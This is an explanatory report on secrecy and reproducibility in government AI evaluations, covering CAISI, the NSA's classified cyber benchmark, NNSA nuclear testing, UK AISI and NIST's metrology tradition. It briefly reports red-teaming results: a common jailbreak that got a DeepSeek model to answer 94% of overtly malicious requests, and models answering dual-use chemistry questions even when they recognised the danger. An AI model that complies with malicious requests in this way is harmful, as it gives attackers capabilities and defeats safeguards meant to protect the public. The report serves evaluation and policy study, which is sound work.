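# Can classified national-security AI evaluations build a cumulative measurement science?

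## What is a classified AI evaluation, and what makes measurement cumulative?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, by giving it tasks and scoring its attempts. Developers evaluate their own models before release. Governments evaluate them too, mainly for abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Part of this government work is classified, meaning that the law restricts it on national-security grounds to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their job. Outsiders may see only the scores, only the questions, or neither. This secrecy matters for the quality of the testing because sciences of measurement have mostly grown through people repeating, disputing and refining one another's results.

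Four public institutions matter most here. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the civilian agency in the US Department of Commerce that maintains the country's measurement standards. CAISI is the AI testing centre inside NIST, and it leads the government's unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, a change that MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported, and took its present longer name in autumn 2026.) The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency whose director decides, under Executive Order 14409, which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models"; Ropes &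 Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, contrasts this with leaving the decision to a civilian body such as NIST. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models since 2023, by its own account in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### The five parts of an evaluation

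Suppose a government laboratory builds a test called Weir to find out whether a new model could help criminals attack a water utility. Weir is invented, but its structure is modeled on The Last Ones, an existing simulation of an attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

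Weir starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with an AI system, by which steps, and where the system would help. Here, five people with ordinary IT skills have one stolen office password and want to reach the controllers that run the pumps. The AI model would help them most in finding a flaw in the control software. The tasks let an AI model attempt this attack on a simulated network of twenty machines, with the pump controller at the far end and five milestones on the way.

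The harness is the software, tools, prompts and budget that the laboratory uses to run the model. Weir's harness lets the model issue commands one at a time and read each output before the next, gives it a standard kit of attack tools, and stops it after 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Small changes to the harness can change a score. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model, mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when the testers left out a prompt the developer had supplied.

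The scoring rule awards one point per milestone, counts each attempt that reaches the controller as a success, and triggers an alarm if more than three attempts in ten succeed. The laboratory then receives the results, which are the number of successes, say four in ten attempts, and transcripts of every command the model typed.

The laboratory can withhold or publish each part separately, which gives 32 combinations, 31 of them with something withheld. It might publish the simulated network but keep the threat model secret because it draws on intelligence about a real gang. Or it might publish the threat model and withhold the network so that no developer can train a model on it. It could publish the tasks but keep the harness secret if the harness used an intelligence agency's own attack tools. Withholding only the scoring rule would keep developers from learning how close a model may come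 to the alarm. The laboratory could also run an entirely public test on a foreign model and withhold only the score, because the score would reveal what the government knows about that model.

Some evaluations already combine non-public tasks with published methods and results. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. It uses non-public tasks, but CAISI published the agent program, the token budget, the scoring rule (the share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes) and GLM-5.2's result, 41.7% with a margin of 4.5 points.

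A laboratory that hides its tasks must usually withhold some of its results too, because transcripts disclose the tasks and a detailed scoring rubric can amount to an answer key. A score alone reveals far less about the tasks.

### Who may see what

Weir's owners could withhold a part of it on any of five grounds, and a different set of people could still see that part under each one. The legal categories here are American, and other governments have their own.

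An authorised official classifies information if they judge that its disclosure would damage national security, and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A reader needs a clearance at that level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Scientific interest alone therefore does not entitle a cleared specialist in another agency to see Weir.

Restricted Data is a separate category under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to mark it, and stays restricted until the government declassifies it. Readers need a clearance that specifically covers it, such as the Department of Energy's Q clearance. Weir contains no nuclear information, but a test of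 nuclear weapons-design knowledge would, and a model's correct answers to that test could also be Restricted Data.

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Details of unfixed weaknesses in a utility's software might qualify. People don't need a clearance to see it, and an agency may share it with anyone who has a lawful government purpose, including contractors and university researchers.

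Commercial confidentiality rests on contracts and trade-secret law, and the parties decide who sees what. It mostly protects what the developer brings to a test, such as an unreleased model. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for such nondisclosure terms when developers give the government early access. Confidentiality can also prevent outsiders from repeating published evaluations. CAISI measured the capabilities of several American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the publicly available versions have them switched on, so even an outsider with every task and setting could not repeat those measurements.

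Finally, an evaluator may choose to withhold material and decide for itself who sees it. The material is usually a held-out test set, which developers and the public never see, so that nobody can train a model on it. Some sets are only partly withheld. In its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a "semi-private" set of reasoning puzzles, meaning that a limited number of third parties may have seen them.

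Some of these restrictions are easier to lift than others. An evaluator can publish its own held-out items whenever it chooses, and CAISI plans to release an in-depth description of PortBench. Releasing material restricted by a contract requires the company's consent. For classified material, an official with the authority to declassify it must decide to do so, and the Department of Energy must also agree if the material is Restricted Data. Outsiders can't see a faulty test item under any of these restrictions, but the fault is much more likely to be discovered eventually if the restriction is easier to lift.

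### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has settled terms for much of this. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012) calls the quantity someone intends to measure the measurand. Repeatability is how close results are when the same operators measure the same thing with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place, over a short time. Reproducibility is how close results are when the places, operators and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may differ too. If Weir's laboratory reruns its ten attempts the next morning and counts five successes where it had four, repeatability looks decent. If a second laboratory rebuilds the network, uses its own agent program and counts one success, reproducibility is poor and someone has to find out why.

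Separate AI evaluations sometimes produce consistent results and sometimes don't. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring metric) and compared some of the model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier public study. The two sets of rankings had a mean correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because the models saw worked examples first in HELM but not in the new study. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies. Two governments using separate test suites got more consistent results. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed American model about four months older, and UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models.

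Measurement uncertainty is a number for the spread of values that one can reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the information used. Weir's four successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The 30% alarm line lies well inside that range. Published AI research often omits such figures, so openness alone has not made reporting them routine. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

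More attempts would narrow Weir's range, but they would not reduce what OIML calls definitional uncertainty. This comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand, and the total uncertainty cannot fall below it. For example, "ability to help criminals attack a water utility" doesn't specify how skilled the criminals are, how long they have, or whether anyone is watching the network. A laboratory specifies these details in the threat model. If it publishes Weir's score but withholds the threat model, readers cannot tell what quantity the score measures.

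Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability or risk that the testers claim to measure. A repeatable score can still be invalid because, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of its target. Desai and colleagues borrow two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same concept should rank models alike (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should rank them less alike (discriminant validity). The benchmarks often failed these checks. Safety tests that shared a concept, such as refusal or bias, agreed weakly with each other, while tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models so similarly that the two concepts were hard to distinguish. A shared scoring format predicted agreement better (regression coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). BBQ, a common bias test, produced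 rankings closer to those of reasoning tests when scored for accuracy, perhaps because a model that reasons badly picks the same wrong answers as a prejudiced one.

Weak agreement between tests does not necessarily mean they are bad, since a concept like bias may have several dimensions, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Their benchmarks were also all single-turn, so the findings apply to a long simulated attack only by analogy. The study excluded benchmarks whose data were not public, which would rule out any classified test. But the team released its own data, so a cleared laboratory could run some of the same models on its secret test and privately compare its results with the published data.

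### How thermometers improved

In a young field, nobody has a correct instrument to check new ones against. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang examined how physicists solved this problem in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, open with the astronomer Edmond Halley's 1693 complaint that each workman graduated thermometers by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A reading of 40 on one thermometer therefore couldn't be compared with a reading on another.

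The remedy was a fixed point, a phenomenon that always takes place at the same temperature, which every maker can mark on the glass. Boiling water looked suitable, but establishing that it always boils at the same temperature requires a trustworthy thermometer, which the fixed point was supposed to provide. Water also does not boil at one consistent temperature, even at a fixed air pressure. *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties* records its author's surprise at this fact. The author ran a reading group on Chang's book at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

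Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes a committee that the Royal Society appointed in 1776 to make thermometry more consistent. The committee recommended holding the thermometer in the steam above boiling water, where the temperature is steadier than in the water itself. Carefully comparing imperfect thermometers was enough to find the source of the problem and make this improvement.

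Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast's introduction to an interview with him describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the outcomes of inquiry to correct it. People first trusted crude instruments because they roughly matched the feeling of hot and cold. The instruments then showed that feeling misleads, since the same lukewarm water seems warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Physicists used better instruments to choose better fixed points, which they then used to improve the instruments. Others later extended the scale to temperatures at which mercury freezes or boils by matching new devices to old ones where their ranges overlapped.

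AI testing differs from this because developers can train a model on a published test, whereas publishing a procedure for boiling water does not change how water boils. Capability may also be more like hardness than temperature. OIML lists Rockwell hardness as an ordinal quantity, meaning that a conventional procedure can rank materials by hardness, but differences and ratios between the values have no physical meaning. Laboratories still share hardness scales, so the comparison does not rule out progress.

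### Five tests

The history and vocabulary suggest five tests for a cumulative measurement science. These tests are a working definition that no standards body has adopted.

1. Repetition: others can repeat the measurement. They need enough of the tasks, harness and scoring rule to get a comparable result, or to discover that they cannot. CAISI did this on a small scale when it reproduced the developer's own scores on two benchmarks, to rule out errors in its installation of GLM-5.2.
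2. Correction: people find errors and correct them. If one misconfigured machine in Weir blocks every attacker, each score is too low until somebody notices, and the correction counts only when the old scores change or carry a warning. The gravest error is a test that measures the wrong thing.
3. Comparison: results lie on a common scale, which is what Halley missed in thermometers.
4. Extension: later work can build on the method, for instance by adding harder tasks when models outgrow the old ones, without losing the link to earlier scores.
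5. A lasting record: the documentation outlives the staff and the institution. Someone who joins the laboratory in ten years can find out what Weir measured, on which model and with which settings.

Evaluators can place models on a common scale without giving them all the same test. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to a table of models' scores on tasks gives each model one ability figure, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. The table can include PortBench's hidden tasks alongside public ones, because the calculation needs only the scores.

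None of the five tests requires the work to be public. The "others" who repeat a measurement could be rival laboratories around the world, or a few dozen cleared people in three agencies who exchange tasks and are free to tell each other they are wrong. If such a closed community met all five tests, its work would be cumulative, even though no outsider could confirm it. But it might be too small or too uniform to notice its own mistakes, and need-to-know rules might prevent its members from seeing each other's files. The definition leaves open whether classified AI testing meets the five tests or has these problems.

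## Who runs restricted AI evaluations, and what do they publish?

### The division of labour of 2024

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, first divided this work among US agencies on 24 October 2024. It made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, developers' main point of contact in government and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests of the most advanced models before release. These tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and a system's ability to act on its own. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk. Other agencies would build "complementary" classified tests in their own fields, with the NSA covering hacking.

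Two agencies would therefore have measured hacking ability, one using tasks it could describe publicly and the other using tasks that could draw on intelligence. If they had ranked the same models differently, anyone with access to both sets of results could have asked why.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration considered NSM-25 outdated and objected that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Trump addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST and who had been a recipient of NSM-25 in 2024.

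NSPM-11 mostly concerns the AI that security agencies use themselves. Its main provision on test methods required the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standardised testing and evaluation methods within 120 days, by 3 October. Two White House officials would review these methods "prior to publication, where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a shared AI test range, and for exchanges of data and models that agencies can reach from several separate secure networks. The exchanges are meant for mission applications, but cleared teams in different agencies could also use them to run the same model and compare results.

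The 2024 division of labour is therefore no longer in force, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not replace it. Some of it survives in practice. NIST says CAISI still leads the unclassified work, and a separate executive order of June 2026 assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA. But neither June document publicly assigns anyone to test commercial models for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Agencies may still do this testing under other authority, or under the classified annex that NSPM-11 requires.

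### More than forty evaluations, a handful of reports

On 5 May 2026, a month before these changes, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, gave regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so CAISI's own work can include classified evaluations.

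At least five of the centre's evaluations have become public reports. Under its first name, it published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, which it ran jointly with the British institute. It later published reports on a group of DeepSeek models in 2025, and on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. Five out of forty would be one in eight, but this is a rough figure because NIST has not listed the forty or explained whether three tests of one model count as one evaluation or three, and the latest report may fall outside the May total.

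The first DeepSeek report shows how much CAISI could disclose. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

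Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier NIST agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The published reports are therefore a skewed sample, mostly of models that anyone can download. They provide little evidence of how CAISI's tests perform on unreleased American models, which outsiders cannot test themselves.

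Even this limited publication stopped in June. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to halt its public model assessments while the government implemented the new executive order (reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. White House officials also told it to take down the May announcement of the three agreements, which would have removed the count of forty from the centre's public record. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and working closely together.

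### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed that order on 2 June. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The process must assess models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

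The departments must consult several officials as they build the process, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The NSA Director then makes the determination after consulting a shorter list: the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST, the country's measurement agency, is not on this second list, so it may advise on how to build the process but has no named role in deciding where the threshold lies.

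The wording leaves some doubt about what the Director determines. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, but a developer can also ask the government whether a particular model meets the designation. If the NSA both sets and applies the threshold, it is responsible for the test, the pass mark and the verdict. An error in the test would then affect the verdict unless someone inside the process, or one of the officials consulted, noticed it.

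Outsiders could notice errors only through one clause, which has the agencies "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define "assessment", so the agencies could share anything from a full set of transcripts to a single word. It does not specify whether the researchers need clearances, who decides what is appropriate, or how soon the agencies must share. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to demand its own model's results.

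In the case of Weir, the invented water-utility test, the clause would let the laboratory send its transcripts to the developer and to a few cleared university researchers, who might spot a misconfigured machine. It would also let the laboratory tell the developer only that its model had crossed the threshold. A closed but cumulative science is possible under Section 3, but the order does not require the repetition, outside review or record-keeping that would produce one.

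Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can decline the voluntary programme but not the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes him warning that the NSA makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". His complaint is mainly about fairness, but it also concerns error. Because developers know their models' quirks well, they may be the most likely to recognise when a badly configured test harness has caused a low score, but they would need to see some of the test to do so.

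Participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the change because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service lists an overly short review period among the scheme's possible gaps. A shorter window leaves less time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result or try a second harness, though evaluators could prepare their tasks in advance and continue testing after release.

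### The framework, from August to December 2026

Besides the secret benchmark, Section 3 called for a voluntary framework setting out how developers submit models. The administration finished it by the deadline but chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part. In the same report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

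It was unclear whether the testing was running at all. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described talks with developers to get "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that he did not confirm whether the voluntary arrangement was fully in operation or whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model. The White House had also told developers that month that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. CAISI has covered these models most in public, and outside laboratories can test them most easily. The NSA could still run its benchmark on them for calibration, but if it tests only the models in the programme, its results will have little overlap with published results.

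Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act for the US AI evaluation framework and related records. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports the group's complaint that the government had described the framework only in general terms. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to four categories of documents.

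The government responded on 30 October by withholding in full all 30 records it had found, 60 pages altogether. It did so despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement with the group. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published on the small news site Bot Mutiny, goes through the index that the government supplied with its refusal. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a seven-page draft executive order. The remaining 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

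The framework is seven pages long, too short to hold a serious cyber benchmark, so it probably contains procedures, and the tasks and threshold are presumably elsewhere. The emails date from 25 June to 17 September, which suggests that officials were treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework. The NSA may have had a working benchmark by then, or officials may have made the first designations without one. In the second case, later benchmark results would not be comparable with those designations.

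On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI was still not publishing its research. The centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was its acting director. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought closer ties could bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

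### What the agencies still release

The agencies continued to publish guidance. In October, the NSA, CAISI, CISA and others jointly issued practices for preparing for and managing security incidents that involve AI. The NSA's announcement (2026) uses the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". Such guidance can draw on secret test results, but readers cannot work out the scores from it or use it to check them.

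Scale AI also introduced a new test that month, developed under a research agreement with CAISI. The test, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 advanced models on it. They answered roughly half the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67%. They also tended to answer even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions as a held-out test set. Some measurement work under CAISI's name therefore reached the public despite CAISI's own silence.

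On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography. AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies assessed these discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems. A bank can use the statement to decide how urgently to upgrade its software, but it does not give cryptographers enough information to test the agencies' conclusion.

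Classified results also come out unofficially. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. A scoring rule would normally distinguish finding a weakness from breaking in through it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public has no way to choose between two incompatible accounts of the same test.

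### The government's reasons and the critics'

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national-security tests can contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson telling reporters about unclassified material: "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government gave more specific grounds, claiming that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security and that the lists of trusted partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

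The strongest security argument for keeping evaluations secret concerns the tasks and the detailed results. A realistic cyber test may contain real, unfixed software flaws or an intelligence agency's own techniques, and publishing it would give these to attackers. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that early knowledge of what a model can do may also help the government's own attackers and defenders, but it doubts that there is much to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is so young.

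Hickok objects that researchers and smaller companies cannot know what the threshold is, how the agencies set it or how consistently they apply it. The NSA could demonstrate consistency without releasing any tasks, for example by publishing how often repeated runs of one model gave the same verdict. So far the government's public reasons do not explain why publishing that figure would be dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the broader argument that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

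In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposes a compromise in which the government would publish a threshold for AI but keep its tests classified. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades, with published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key in bits, and classified assessment methods. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a threshold of cyber capability has no definite meaning apart from the test that measures it. A developer would learn very little from a published pass mark of 30% on a secret test. De Mooy also suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by the classified tests. Developers can calculate computing power themselves, though it is at best a rough proxy for hacking skill. They would know from the screen whether to expect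 a review, but would learn little about whether the review measured anything well.

### Nuclear testing and the British institute

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. Anthropic described the arrangement in the system card, or safety document, that it released with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company does not publish the results. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company cannot inspect the underlying evidence about its own model.

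The collaboration did produce something that people without clearances can measure and improve. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as questions about power stations or medicine. Anthropic used the list to write artificial test conversations and to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into those two groups. In 2025 it reported that the classifier was right about 96% of the time in preliminary tests on artificial conversations. That figure does not measure how much the underlying model knows about building a weapon.

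UK AISI also withholds much of its material, but it publishes far more than the NSA or NNSA. In 2024, it said it planned to publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential, since developers might otherwise manipulate the tests. Its first results, published in May 2024, covered five models under code names and included scores on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. Since then it has named models and published comparisons between them, such as its cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also makes Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its evaluations, freely available. Outside laboratories can therefore find and report bugs in that part of the harness, even though they cannot see the questions.

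Much of UK AISI's secrecy is its own choice. It selects which results to publish, and readers cannot tell from the published scores whether the unpublished ones are similar.

### What the public can see

The table below shows how much five programmes disclose about each part of their evaluations. "Partly public" covers anything from a general description to full details of some tests. "Secret" means the institution withholds that part, and "unknown" means no official has publicly described it in any useful detail. The whole NSA row is secret because the order classifies the entire benchmarking process, although the agencies may share results with chosen developers and researchers. CAISI appears twice because it has explained its published evaluations in some detail but has disclosed little about the others except that developers often remove the safeguards first.

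| Programme | Threat model | Tasks | Harness | Scoring rule | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, published evaluations | Partly public | Partly public | Partly public | Partly public | Public |
| CAISI, unpublished evaluations | Unknown | Unknown | Partly public | Unknown | Secret |
| NSA benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| NNSA tests of Anthropic's models | Unknown | Secret | Unknown | Unknown | Secret |
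| UK AISI | Partly public | Partly public | Partly public | Partly public | Partly public |

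## How does the NIST tradition make measurements build on one another?

NIST, the US standards agency, has helped laboratories compare and correct their measurements since Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It took its current name in 1988. Its methods rely heavily on publication, but several also require somebody to hide part of the test.

### Reference materials and interlaboratory studies

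A reference material is a batch of some substance whose properties a standards laboratory has measured and certified. A steelworks can buy steel with a certified carbon content of 0.40%, analyse it by its usual method and compare the result with the certified value. If it gets 0.45%, and its results normally vary by much less than 0.05 percentage points, its method has a fault, which it can look for before it analyses unknown steel. Two steelworks that have both made this check can compare their results without exchanging samples.

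By the early 1950s the Bureau was selling "standard samples" of alloys, rubber compounds and radioactive elements, mainly so that industrial chemists could calibrate their procedures. *The Kelly Committee*, Physics Today's summary of a 1953 outside review of the Bureau, notes that the samples cost little compared with their worth. The money went to the Treasury, so sales did not pay for replacements, and the reviewers thought the programme urgently needed more funds.

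An interlaboratory study tests the procedure as well as the people using it. The organiser sends portions of one material to, say, ten laboratories, and each measures its portion several times by the same written method. The scatter within each laboratory's results shows how repeatable the method is, and the extra scatter between laboratories shows how far it falls short of being reproducible. If nine laboratories agree and one does not, that one probably has a problem. If each laboratory's own results are consistent but all ten laboratories disagree with one another, the written method probably leaves out something important, such as how long to heat the sample, and its writers should revise it.

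The participants don't need to know the true value in advance. Organisers often conceal it until every result is in, because a chemist who knows the expected answer may stop looking for errors after getting it.

### Drafts and public comment

NIST usually publishes guidance as a draft, invites comments for a fixed period, revises the text and then issues a final version. Someone who has tried the proposed method can report a fault before others adopt it. The record is best when NIST also publishes the comments and its replies, because readers ten years later can see why a rule was written as it was and whether anyone objected.

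NIST publishes the comments it receives on its cryptographic standards, but its practice on AI has varied. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), CAISI took comments on its guidance about the misuse of AI models by email and through a numbered docket on the government's public comment website. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it accepted comments on AI 800-2, its 2026 draft on benchmark testing, only by email and did "not plan to publish this feedback", although it warned that the emails might be subject to public disclosure. The public record for that draft therefore consists of whatever letters the commenters chose to post themselves. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, a framework for AI evaluation, and said only that it might release them.

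### Testing face recognition on hidden photographs

NIST's face recognition evaluation is one of its longest-running tests of software, in a series that began in 1994. Any organisation in the world may take part free of charge, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, which sets out the test's purpose and the exact interface a program must use. Identity Week's *NIST launches new face recognition evaluation* reported that NIST put a draft of the interface document online for public review for the 2018 round.

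Developers then send NIST working software. In 2012 NIST required a compiled library that it could link to its own C++ program and run under Linux. Compiled code lets NIST run the algorithm without learning how it works. The test takes place on NIST's computers, so the developer never receives the photographs.

The evaluation covers two tasks. In verification, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches a large gallery for a person whose name the searcher does not know. According to NIST (2020), the main collection for the identification test held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, with smaller sets of 3.2 million webcam images and 200,000 side views. Developers could not use any of these for training or testing. Another 2.5 million press and amateur photographs came from the internet, so developers might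 have seen some of them but did not know which ones NIST had chosen.

Face recognition software can miss someone who is in the gallery (a false negative) or return a match for someone who is not (a false positive). A developer can trade one error for the other by changing how similar two faces must look before the program declares a match. Evaluators therefore hold the false positive rate fixed and compare the false negative rates. NIST publishes these figures beside each developer's name.

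NIST ran the 2018 identification test in three phases and gave developers technical feedback between them. It published results for 127 algorithms from 41 developers in November 2018, and later added 76 algorithms from 42 developers. The best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from about 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. NIST attributed most of the gain to deep neural networks. Developers would surely have adopted these anyway, but without a common test, buyers would have had only each company's own claims about how much its product had improved.

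Feedback can help developers fix bugs, but over many rounds it can also help them tune a program to images they have never seen. NIST later limited each developer to one new algorithm every four months, which at least slows this tuning.

NIST has also corrected its results publicly. In March 2020 it revised its mugshot results after removing images that should not have been in the test sets, and it recorded the change in the report's log, which NIST (2021) reproduces. The same revision added a table showing how false negatives increase with the time between two photographs of a person. When NIST dropped older algorithms from the current report, it kept their results in archived editions.

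NIST later extended the evaluation to new questions. In 2019 it used more than 18 million images to compare error rates across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms. It has since moved the analysis of images, including their quality, into a separate programme. AFCEA, an association for defence electronics, reported that the programme's results would inform an international standard for face image quality.

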